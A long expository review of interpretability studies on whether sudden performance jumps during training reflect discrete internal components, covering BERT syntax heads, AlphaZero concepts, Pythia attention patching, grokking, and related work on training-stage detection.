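In BERT, a model that fills in blanked-out words, the internal change comes shortly before the gain in performance. Some of its heads specialize in grammatical relations. For example, one may attend from a noun to the adjective that describes it, and another from a verb to its object. To measure this specialization, Chen and colleagues found the head for each relation whose strongest attention most often linked the right two words. They then calculated how often these heads were right across a sample of newspaper articles. They tested the network's grammar with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The network gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

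During the steep drop in BERT's loss, the grammatical attention appeared first, within a short window, and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and the BLiMP score began to rise steeply only after the attention had levelled off. The order was the same with all three seeds, and both changes remained sharp when Chen and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones.

To test whether the attention caused the grammar, they added a term to the loss:

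total loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ penalizes this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ rewards it. Results in the table are averages over three seeds after 100,000 training steps.

| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
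| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training eliminated the sharp rise in the BLiMP score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. But the suppressed networks still scored 17 points above chance, compared with 24 for normal ones, so they learned much of what BLiMP tests without it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the network eventually develops alternatives for some of these abilities.

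Promoting grammatical attention left the BLiMP score unchanged and made the loss considerably worse. Among 25 other BERT models that differed only in their seeds, those with more grammatical attention were no better at grammar. A threshold could reconcile these results with the effect of suppression, since the network may need only a certain amount of this attention and every normal run may exceed it. The BLiMP score in the networks with promoted attention started to rise before the attention had levelled off, which fits this explanation.

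The intervention may also have affected more than grammar. The words grammatically linked to a blank are often the most useful for guessing it, so penalizing attention between linked words could weaken other abilities. Chen and colleagues accept that they may have changed some closely related factor, but note that when they shifted the timing of the structure, the gain in grammar still followed it. Brief suppression made the structure form sooner once they lifted the penalty, while long suppression prevented the usual spike.

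In this case, an internal change contributed to a jump, but the change involved many heads for many relations, so it was quite different from a single discrete component. A researcher who saw only the loss curve would also have counted one event instead of two.

### Named concepts in chess

Chess suits this question because players had named many of its concepts long before anyone trained a network on the game. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied when during training human concepts became readable from the network's activity.

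"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" defines a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. The concept "has both bishops" is 1 if the player to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. "King safety" can take many values. The researchers took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores such features separately, and wrote 116 more. They then trained linear probes to predict each concept from the activity of each of AlphaZero's 20 layers, at many checkpoints over a million training steps. The positions came from human games and stayed the same throughout, so improvements in the probes' predictions from one checkpoint to the next had to come from changes in AlphaZero.

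Many concepts became easier to read in AlphaZero's network from around step 32,000, when its choice of moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results. Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation did poorly at first, improved substantially after step 16,000 and levelled off at step 128,000. This improvement took up a small part of the million-step run but spanned an eightfold increase in training. Because many concepts became easier to read at the same time, we can't tell from the timing which of them, if any, made AlphaZero play better.

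McGrath and colleagues find it intuitive that a sharp rise in a probe's accuracy is stronger evidence that the network is computing a concept. The rise makes it less likely that the probe computed the concept by itself, since the probe was equally powerful before the rise. But like any probe result, it doesn't show that the network uses the concept, and the probe may be detecting another property that usually occurs with the concept.

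Changing the board often can't isolate a single concept, because chess concepts depend on one another. Suppose a queen is pinned, meaning that it shields its king from an attacking piece. Moving the queen to safety removes the concept "the queen can be captured" but introduces the concept "the king is in check". Changing the network's activity directly avoids this problem, but may push the network into a state that never occurs in normal play, where we can learn little from its behaviour.

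The study comes closer to showing that AlphaZero uses the concepts when it compares them with the network's own estimate of who is winning. Early in training, material (the pieces each side has left) predicted that estimate best. King safety and mobility became important only relatively late. This evidence is still correlational. Named human concepts also don't cover everything AlphaZero has learned, so even perfect probes for them would miss some of its components. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that human games lack, and tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn new concepts extracted from the network.

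### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues tested the third premise more directly than any of these studies. They took what a network had gained in a jump and copied it into a checkpoint from before the jump. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Every run had 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart.

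Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying test, the prompt was a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token. In the second test, the model had to complete "atten" with "tion" after "attention" had already appeared. In the third, it had to give the next entry in a numbered list. In the fourth, it had to continue a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

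The researchers counted a capability as present once the model assigned the correct token the highest probability. They found the first such checkpoint by binary search, testing a checkpoint in the middle of the run, then one in the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. It works only if the model never loses the capability again, and they checked that this was true.

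The timing varied between seeds, but larger models acquired the capabilities earlier on average. In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose steeply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause the jump. The rise might still look gradual with more frequent checkpoints, because a thousand steps of Pythia's training cover about 2 billion tokens, not much less than the whole window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

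To find out what had changed, the researchers divided the work of each head into two parts. The output of a head is the product

*S* × *V*,

where *V* contains the information available at each position, and *S*, the attention pattern, contains the weights with which the head combines it. Suppose three positions offer the values 0, 0 and 6. A head that attends to all three equally outputs 2. If it puts 90% of its attention on the third and 5% on each of the others, it outputs 5.4. The available information is the same in both cases, and only the attention differs.

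Baherwani and colleagues ran the same prompt through the last checkpoint without the capability and the first one with it. They then replaced the attention pattern of one head in the earlier network with the pattern from the later network, and left the earlier network's *V* and everything else as they were. After doing this for each head in turn, they selected the 16 heads that most increased the probability of the correct token and replaced all 16 patterns at once. (They first excluded heads whose attention to the first token of the prompt had increased at every position, a common pattern that is hard to interpret.)

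The 16 patterns together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. This intervention narrows down what the earlier network lacked. Its MLPs, later layers and the information available to its heads were already good enough to produce the right answer once the heads attended to the right places.

The result is easy to overstate because, when the later network copies a string, its attention points to the position of the answer. The transferred pattern therefore gives the earlier network that position but not the ability to find it. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, which favours a large effect.

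No single head accounted for the jump. Recovery increased as the researchers replaced more patterns, and copying required both a head that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the token to be copied, the pair that Olsson and colleagues described. The result supports the third premise if a component can consist of several heads, but contradicts it if a component has to be a single head.

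The set of heads also depended on the copying prompt, as did the timing of the jump within a run. The researchers compared the 16 most important heads for pairs of prompts in seven runs of the largest model. The two sets shared between 2 and 10 heads, and about 6 on average, whereas random sets would share only one or two. Different prompts thus relied on partly the same mechanism. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the timing varies because a network may learn the copying procedure at one time and learn when to apply it at others. Because the jumps come at different times, a score averaged over many prompts would rise less steeply than the score on any one of them.

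In the test with Mary and John, the jump reflected only the correction of an existing component. Before the jump, one of the important heads put much of its attention on "John". Afterwards, most of that attention went to "Mary". The head had already been doing something similar, but incorrectly. Such a correction looks the same on a score curve as the arrival of a new component.

All the tasks were elementary, and all the models had fewer than a billion parameters. The paper leaves open whether more sophisticated capabilities in larger models arise in the same way.

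### One row at a time

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern with which to compare a network's own. Baherwani and colleagues therefore designed a task that does. The network receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 output bits, each of which is the parity of three particular input bits. A matrix *A* with 16 rows and 16 columns specifies the rule:

*y* = *A* × *x* (mod 2).

Each row of *A* contains three 1s, which mark the input bits that determine one output bit. If row 5 has its 1s in columns 2, 7 and 11, and the input bits there are 1, 1 and 0, their sum is even, so the fifth output bit is 0. The researchers kept the matrix fixed throughout a training run, and the network, a one-layer transformer with eight heads, had to learn it from examples.

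The loss alternated between long flat stretches and steep drops. When the researchers separated the loss by output bit, they found that the network learned one row of the matrix at each drop. Attention maps for one of these drops show that, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from attending almost evenly to all the input bits to attending to the correct ones for that row.

They tracked this change with *entropy*, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For attention weights *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, it is −Σ *s*ᵢ ln *s*ᵢ. Equal attention to 16 bits gives an entropy of ln 16, or 2.77, and equal attention to three bits gives ln 3, or 1.10. The two heads' entropy, summed over all output positions, fell sharply when the loss on that output bit did.

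This is the clearest match between jumps and parts of a problem in any of these studies. Counting the drops shows how many rows the network had learned. But the researchers built the task from 16 independent rows, so the task was bound to have separate parts to learn. The order in which the network learned the rows varied with the seed and did not indicate which rows were more basic.

A row doesn't correspond to a single head either. If each of the 16 rows used two heads, as this one did, each of the eight heads would be used for four rows on average, so ablating a head would damage several rows. To remove only one row, a researcher would have to change the heads' attention at a single output position.

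Baherwani and colleagues also intervened during training by adding a multiple of *A* to the scores from which each head calculates its attention. This steered the heads towards the correct input bits, and the network then learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The effect was largest on a harder version with eight 1s in each row, where the network finished learning in under 1,000 steps but made almost no progress in 10,000 without the intervention. The flat stretches therefore came from finding the right bits, which was harder than calculating their parity.

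A further task, based on cellular automata, suggests that the search is harder when there are more tokens to search. In a cellular automaton, a row of cells changes step by step, and a lookup table determines each cell's new value from three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The loss stayed flat for longer when the rows were longer, even though the rule was no more complicated. With 512 cells per row, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps unless the researchers steered its attention. Increasing the number of different rules mostly left the length of the flat stretch unchanged. Similarly, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the time until an induction head emerged in a simplified transformer grew with the square of the context length. A late jump can thus mean that the relevant tokens were hard to find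 among many others, rather than that the network was slow to learn a difficult idea.

### Is an attention pattern a concept?

The argument from sudden gains also depends on the components being conceptual, which includes working in new cases. An attention pattern determines only where a head gets its information. The rest of the head and later layers determine how the network uses that information.

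The induction pair is the strongest candidate for a concept. It carries out an operation that people can state, "continue as before", even on sequences of random tokens that the network has never seen. It may also do more than literal copying. In their largest model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passed the random-token test and also attended to the matching words in earlier English and French versions of a sentence while the model processed the German version. They present this as an anecdotal example, and it doesn't establish how often heads generalize this way.

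The patterns in the matrix task are much less convincing as concepts. "Attend to bits 2, 7 and 11" works for all 65,536 possible inputs, but it would be useless with any other matrix. It also specifies only which bits to read, without including the calculation of their parity.

Grammatical attention lies between these two cases. A head that links adjectives to their nouns seems to track a relation that grammarians also recognize. In English, however, the noun often comes directly after the adjective, so a head that always attended to the next word would also be right much of the time. Phrases such as "ugly old nests" would help distinguish the two kinds of head, because the word after "ugly" is not the noun.

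For example, to write the tens digit of 27 + 35, a network has to take the units digits 7 and 5 into account, so some head has to attend to them. Suppose that a network's score on such sums jumps, and that copying the new attention pattern into the checkpoint before the jump makes the earlier network carry correctly. The earlier network must then already have been able to compute from a 7 and a 5 that a carry was due. The jump would mark when the network began to attend to the right digits. The ability to compute the carry, which is the part that most deserves to be called "carrying", would have formed earlier.

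## Components that form before a jump or without one

As the carrying example suggests, a component can form well before a score jumps. A component may also form while the score rises smoothly, and a score may rise steeply without any abrupt change inside the network.

### Steady growth that looks sudden

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. A stack of such layers can compute only what a single layer can. Yet during training these networks improve rapidly after long plateaus, and their mathematics is simple enough to show why.

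In the smallest case, a number passes through two weights, *a* and *b*, so the network multiplies it by *u* = *ab*. Training should bring *u* to a target *s*. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other:

*T* d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*) and *T* d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*),

where *T* is a constant that sets the pace. If the two weights start out equal, their product obeys

*T* d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*).

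Changing *a* has little effect while *b* is tiny, and vice versa, so both weights grow slowly at first. The table shows *u* for a target of 1 and two starting values.

| Time | Start at 0.001 | Start at 0.000001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1*T* | 0.007 | 0.000007 |
| 2*T* | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| 3*T* | 0.29 | 0.0004 |
| 4*T* | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| 5*T* | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 6*T* | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 7*T* | above 0.99 | 0.55 |
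| 8*T* | above 0.99 | 0.90 |

If *u* starts at 0.001, it reaches half its target after about 3.5*T* and takes about 2.2*T* to climb from 10% to 90%. Starting at 0.000001 doubles the time to reach half the target but doesn't change how long the climb takes. When the jump happens therefore depends on how small the starting weights are.

During the flat stretch, *u* already grows about sevenfold in every interval of length *T*, its fastest relative growth in the whole run, so nothing new appears at the jump. On a logarithmic axis, *u* would rise in a nearly straight line from the first step. A network with only one weight *w* would follow *T* d*w*/d*t* = *s* − *w* and improve fastest at the start, so the flat stretch comes from having two factors whose growth depends on each other.

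For larger linear networks, Saxe and colleagues split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns called modes. In a data set about living things, one mode might separate animals from plants and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. Under suitable starting conditions, each mode follows the equation above with its own *s*, so a mode that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. In a simulation with 32 items arranged in a family tree, the formula closely approximated the learning curves of linear networks that started from small random weights. It also fitted the curves of a non-linear network, though the researchers warn that this probably depends on the problem.

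A researcher could reasonably call the modes components, and the network masters them one after another. But a checkpoint from the flat stretch already contains a weak version of each, so the jump doesn't mark when a mode first appears.

### A circuit hidden behind memorized answers

The clearest example of a component that forms before a jump comes from modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose steeply to nearly 100%. Researchers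 call this delayed success on new examples grokking, and it occurred with all five random seeds.

The finished network treats each number as an angle. On a dial with 113 marks, 113 steps make a full turn, so 130 and 17 point in the same direction. The network represents a number *a* by the sine and cosine of *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is a frequency. Its attention heads and MLP then combine the two inputs using the identity

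cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and the matching one for the sine. Finally, the network computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) for every possible answer *c*. This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

A single frequency can't clearly separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network added up the results from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and the one that is off by 8 only about 1.4. Ablation confirmed that the network relied on this method. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%.

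Nanda and colleagues then went back to earlier checkpoints with two new measures. The *restricted loss* keeps only the five frequencies in the output and shows how well the general circuit works alone. The *excluded loss* removes those frequencies and is calculated on the training pairs, where it shows how well the network does from memory. Together, these measures divided training into three phases:

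- **Memorization** lasted until about pass 1,400. The network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation** lasted until about pass 9,400. The ordinary losses on training and test pairs hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was gradually replacing memorized answers with the general circuit.
- **Clean-up** lasted until about pass 14,000. The memorized answers disappeared, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

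Weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks all parameters, probably causes the clean-up. The circuit needs smaller parameters than a table of memorized answers, so once the circuit works, the network can lose the table with little effect on its performance. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never grokked modular addition.

The memorized table also explains why the test score lagged behind the circuit. For pairs outside the training data, the table produces useless output that interferes with the circuit's answer. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes this output as noise that severely hampers the general method. The jump in test accuracy therefore came largely from the removal of one component, the table, and a researcher who dated the addition circuit by that jump would place its formation thousands of passes too late. But the circuit was not quite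 finished before the jump. The restricted loss kept falling during clean-up, and its curve bent at about the time the test loss began to drop.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. Barez and colleagues report that this account correctly predicted two other effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has grokked goes back to memorizing when trained further on too little data. In "semi-grokking", test accuracy rises late but only part of the way. The delay also depends on the amount of data. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough training pairs, training and test loss fell sharply at the same time.

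A practical drawback of the two measures is that a researcher has to know the finished network's five frequencies before looking for them in earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say that their measures can't predict when a jump will occur. Working out the circuit took a great deal of manual effort, even for a tiny network with one task.

### The last component gets the credit

When a task needs several components, exact-match accuracy stays near zero until the last one forms, so the jump comes after the others have formed. Suppose a network can add long numbers only if it lines up digits of equal place value, adds pairs of digits and carries, and these components form at steps 2,000, 5,000 and 9,000. The jump at step 9,000 shows only when carrying formed. With another seed, carrying might form first and lining up digits last, and the same jump would then show when lining up digits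 formed.

Ablating the finished network can't show the order in which the three components formed, because removing any of them would ruin the score. Simpler test questions can help. One-digit sums with answers below 10 need no carrying, so a network might pass them from step 5,000. A more direct test is patching, in which a researcher copies each component's activity separately from a checkpoint after the jump into one just before it. Only the carrying activity should raise the score, since the earlier network already has the other two components.

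The components may not be complete before the jump, though. A part that detects carries brings no benefit until a later part uses its output, and the later part has nothing to use until the detector works. Like the weights *a* and *b*, the two can grow slowly together for a long time and strengthen each other rapidly at the end, in which case neither finishes forming last. A single attention head has the same problem, because it has to both attend to the right position and pass on the right information.

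### An early signal that may not be specific

If components form before a score rises, some measurement of a network's activity might predict the rise. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) looked for such a measurement in transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each network was trained on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting and multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. Billa counted a task as acquired once accuracy was at least 50% at three checkpoints in a row.

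The most useful measurement was RankMe, which estimates how many independent directions a network's activity effectively uses. If the activity is spread equally over four directions, RankMe is 4. If one direction has 97% of the activity and three others have 1% each, it is about 1.2. RankMe equals exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the share of activity in direction *i*.

RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 training steps on every task, then recovered. On the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), accuracy reached 50% only after RankMe had reached its low point, at every model size. The smallest network, for example, took 5,700 steps to learn two-digit addition. On easy tasks, the larger networks reached 50% while RankMe was still falling, so it gave no warning.

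Billa found the same pattern in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. On a test of logical deduction, RankMe reached its low point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still 0% at step 10,000, then rose to 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Billa puts the gap between RankMe's recovery and the gain in accuracy at about 49,000 steps. Seven easier benchmarks gave no early signal.

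RankMe fell before networks acquired each of the hard tasks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Billa classified tasks as easy or hard by how long networks took to acquire them, and RankMe always fell within the first 1,000 steps, so the fall was bound to precede any ability that took thousands of steps. Among the hard tasks, RankMe predicted the order of acquisition no better than chance. In the smaller Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, RankMe fell and recovered in the same way on logical deduction, but accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. The signal therefore looks more like a general stage of early training than the formation of a particular component.

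Billa also trained linear probes to read the correct answer tokens from the networks' activity just before they learned each task. On copying five digits, the smallest network got no answers completely right, but the probe got 81% of the tokens right. With independent errors, that would give 35% fully correct answers, so the activity seems to have contained information that the network could not yet use. For multiplication, the difference between the probe's accuracy of 76% and the network's 44% could come entirely from the scoring, because a three-digit answer whose digits are each right 76% of the time is fully correct only 44% of the time, again assuming independent errors. The probes could also have computed part of the answers themselves, since they did well on number comparisons even when the network's weights were random.

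### Splitting the loss to find carrying

A component can also form without any visible jump, because its effect gets lost among other changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* looks for such cases by splitting the loss twice, first by example and then by direction in parameter space. A direction here is a fixed recipe for changing all the parameters at once, such as raising one weight by 3 for every 2 that another one falls. The method has five steps:

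1. At successive checkpoints, find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Each new direction has to be at right angles to the earlier ones.
2. Discard directions along which the average loss rose over the whole of training.
3. For each example, estimate how much of the change in its loss came from movement along each remaining direction.
4. Add up these changes over time, which gives every example a separate loss curve for each direction.
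5. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have a similar shape.

The third step multiplies the slope of the loss along a direction by the distance the parameters moved along it, with a correction for curvature. Suppose the loss on one digit falls by 0.5 for each unit of movement in some direction, and the parameters move 0.2 units that way. This direction then accounts for a fall of 0.1. If movement in another direction raises the loss by 0.06 over the same period, the ordinary loss curve falls by only 0.04, which hides the larger improvement.

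The researchers tried this on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums, measured the losses every 20 steps, and used up to 50 directions. They checked how many digits in each group had received a carry. The table gives the purest group that each method found and the share of groups whose sudden change came after step 1,000, by which point the average loss had levelled off.

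| What the researchers grouped | Carries in the purest group | Groups with a late, hidden change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary loss curves | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual parameter | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by direction | 97% | 36% |

A purity of 51% is close to chance, since 49.5% of hundreds digits in random sums receive a carry. The ordinary loss curves separated digits by their position in the answer, because the network learned the positions at different times, but carrying showed up only after the split.

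Comparing the purest groups somewhat favours the new method, because it regroups the examples for every direction and so has more chances to produce a pure group. But another group the paper shows, from one of the two leading directions, was 90% carries, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky group. This is good evidence that a smooth loss curve can hide an abrupt change related to carrying. It is weaker evidence of a component, because a direction in parameter space can involve every head and MLP in the network, so finding one doesn't identify a separate part that a researcher could remove.

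The researchers also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They began with 30 directions and kept 26. They labeled the groups by the parts of speech of each predicted word and the three words before it. In 22 of the 26 directions, at least one group had a simple label, with no more than two parts of speech. One group mostly involved predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the loss sometimes fell on phrases that rename a noun, such as "Paris, the capital", while rising on similar-looking items in lists, and sometimes did the reverse. Groups based on the ordinary loss showed sudden changes only very early in training.

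These labels are less convincing than the carrying result because nobody knew in advance which skills the model would learn. The researchers refined the automatic labels by hand after reading the ten most typical examples in each group. A single direction could also mix several concepts, and the paper calls the ideal choice of directions an open problem. Applying the method to large models would be difficult because it needs closely spaced checkpoints and calculations of curvature that take a lot of compute.

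### A network that learns algebra from scratch in every text

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, observed both sharp and gradual gains in the same network and traced several of the mechanisms behind them. Their task uses mathematical groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements, such as the hours on a clock under addition. The network saw sequences of facts such as "km = t", in which letters stand for elements of small groups, and had to complete further facts. The researchers reassigned the letters at random for every sequence, so the network couldn't memorize a table or attach a fixed angle to each symbol the way the modular addition network did.

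The transformer had four layers with eight heads each and was trained on sequences of 200 facts about groups with up to ten elements. It became nearly perfect on the task, even for groups of eight elements that it had not seen in training. Todd and colleagues identified five strategies that could produce correct answers and built a separate test for each. The examples below use a clock with three hours, on which *k*, *m* and *t* stand for 0, 1 and 2. The last row gives a general rule instead of an example. Accuracies are for sequences of 50 facts.

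| Strategy | Example | Accuracy | Gain during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | *mt* = *k* appeared earlier | 100% | Sharp |
| Copying with the order swapped | *tm* = *k* appeared, so *mt* = *k* | 98% | Sharp |
| Identity | *km* = *m* shows that *k* changes nothing, so *kt* = *t* | 99% | Gradual |
| Cancellation | *mk* = *m* and *mm* = *t* rule out *m* and *t*, so *mt* = *k* | 97% | Gradual |
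| Associativity | *ab* = *c*, *bd* = *e* and *cd* = *f* give *ae* = *f* | 60% | Last, and incomplete |

Cancellation works because combining *m* with each element gives every element exactly once. Associativity works because *ae* = *a*(*bd*) = (*ab*)*d* = *cd* = *f*. Accuracy on associativity was 57% with 100 facts, no better than with 50.

To find out how the network copies, the researchers patched one head at a time from sequences in which the answer could be copied into ones in which it couldn't. Patching head 6 of layer 3 raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head had an effect of 0.48 when the order was swapped, and again no other head came close. When the researchers planted a false fact that matched the question, the head also promoted the false answer, so it copies answers whether or not they are right.

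The network uses two mechanisms to answer identity questions. Head 1 of layer 3 raises the probability of both letters in the question, and head 6 lowers the probability of the letter already shown to be the identity, which leaves the other as the answer. The researchers tested this by shifting the network's activity on an unrelated question towards the pattern typical of identity questions. The network then favoured both letters about equally. When they also inserted a false fact that presented one letter as the identity, the network answered with the other.

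For cancellation, the network tracks which letters belong to the group and which it can rule out. Todd and colleagues looked for the letters in the group in a 16-dimensional part of the last layer's activity. Swapping this part between two sequences changed the answer as predicted in 99.8% of cases. This evidence is less independent than the evidence from patching single heads, because they had trained a procedure to find the part that produced this effect.

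Tests at successive checkpoints showed that the network first learned where to put equals signs and commas. Then it learned which letters belonged together and began to favour both letters in identity questions, which it got right about 50% of the time. The next steep fall in the loss came with copying, first in the original order and then in the swapped order. After that, identity and cancellation improved steadily and in parallel, and associativity came last. The stages came in the same order across seeds and configurations.

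The paper's section heading, "Phase Transitions Correspond to Learning of Discrete Skills", fits copying much better than it fits identity and cancellation. The network learned those two without sharp transitions, although researchers can alter each mechanism's effects separately. On questions that the network could not answer by copying, its overall accuracy stayed low and then rose abruptly, so this combined score alone would have given a different impression.

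On the identity questions, the network learned to favour both letters before it could copy, but it still needed to suppress the identity letter. Dating the whole mechanism by when the network mastered these questions would therefore place its first part too late.

Copying comes close to fitting the argument from sudden gains, because it improved sharply and has one dominant head, head 6. However, the causal tests used the finished network and the training curves measured only the network's answers, so they don't show whether head 6 began to do the copying when copying improved. Head 6 also suppresses the identity letter, so it isn't specific to copying.

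### Stages in the shape of the loss

The methods described so far require researchers to know which task or mechanism to look for, or at least to label what they find. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to detect stages of training from the loss alone. They used the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely the parameters have to be set to keep the loss low, so a higher λ indicates a more complex solution. Around a given setting of the parameters, the volume of settings whose loss is at most ε higher shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero. For example, if the loss is *x*² + *y*², both parameters matter and λ is 1, so reducing ε a hundredfold reduces the area a hundredfold. If the loss is *x*² and *y* makes no difference, λ is 1/2 and the area shrinks only tenfold.

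Researchers trained a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and estimated λ throughout training. They placed a boundary between stages wherever λ briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads.

| Steps | Fall in loss | Change in λ | What the model was learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–900 | 2.33 | +26.4 | Predicting from the current token alone |
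| 900–6,500 | 1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | 0.18 | −1.6 | Attending to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | 0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads, which copy from earlier text |
| 17,000–50,000 | 0.34 | +1.8 | No major change found |

An early trace of the induction circuit appeared in the second stage. The heads that would later form the circuit began writing to and reading from a shared part of the residual stream before their attention patterns or the model's answers showed any related change. The model's use of earlier text improved as it completed this circuit, which had begun to form thousands of steps before.

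The paper originally claimed that learning from context emerges in "discrete developmental stages". Much of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A model can't learn sequences of three or four tokens until it can use their positions, and it can't build an induction head of this kind until another head attends to the previous token. If each ability depends on others forming first, training will produce a series of S-shaped curves even if the geometry of the loss plays no special role. The stages are also only roughly discrete. The one in which induction heads formed lasted 8,500 steps, or 17% of the run, and attention to the previous token kept increasing from one stage into the next.

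A later version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), is more cautious. It reports similar stages with other seeds but says that they only "roughly coincided" with changes inside the model, and it leaves establishing a causal link to future work. It also says that changes in larger models will probably be more gradual, with brief pauses between them. Its main reply to the simpler explanation is the practical one that estimating λ can reveal a change before anyone understands the mechanism, whereas calculating the restricted and excluded losses required a full account of the finished circuit. However, λ does not necessarily give early warning of an ability. Billa calculated it for the smallest network and found no distinct event before an ability appeared.

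In the online dialogue *singular learning theory and bridging from ml to brain*, Baker defends the geometric view for larger systems. Baker argues that critical points, which are parameter settings where the loss has no slope in any direction, may still dominate the path of training even if the loss curve has no clear plateaus. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a smooth curve no longer counts against it.

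Measurements of single heads suggest that some components form gradually. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) calculated versions of λ for separate parts of a two-layer transformer and found that its heads took on distinct roles progressively during training. They also used the method to find a previously unknown circuit for sequences of several tokens. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) derives a similar process in a simplified mathematical model. In this model, all the heads first learn the easiest pattern in the data, quickly and together, and then slowly diverge.

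## Whether components are shared between tasks and add up to the larger problem

The argument's fourth and fifth premises are that a network uses its new component in other tasks and that the larger problem consists of such components. Researchers can test both premises with composite tasks, which they build by chaining simpler tasks, so they know which simpler tasks each one contains. If the premises hold, a network should learn the simpler tasks first, use what it learned in the composite task, and succeed at it once it has learned all the simpler ones.

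### The order in which models learn

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tested this on ordinary language models. It used 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" and naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". It scored ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, by exact match at about 20 checkpoints each. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

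The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with copying first and multistep arithmetic among the last. The researchers compared the orders with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models and was never below 0.64. But when they counted a task as learned once a model reached 80% of its own best score on it, the average fell to 0.50. For one pair, the largest OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.08.

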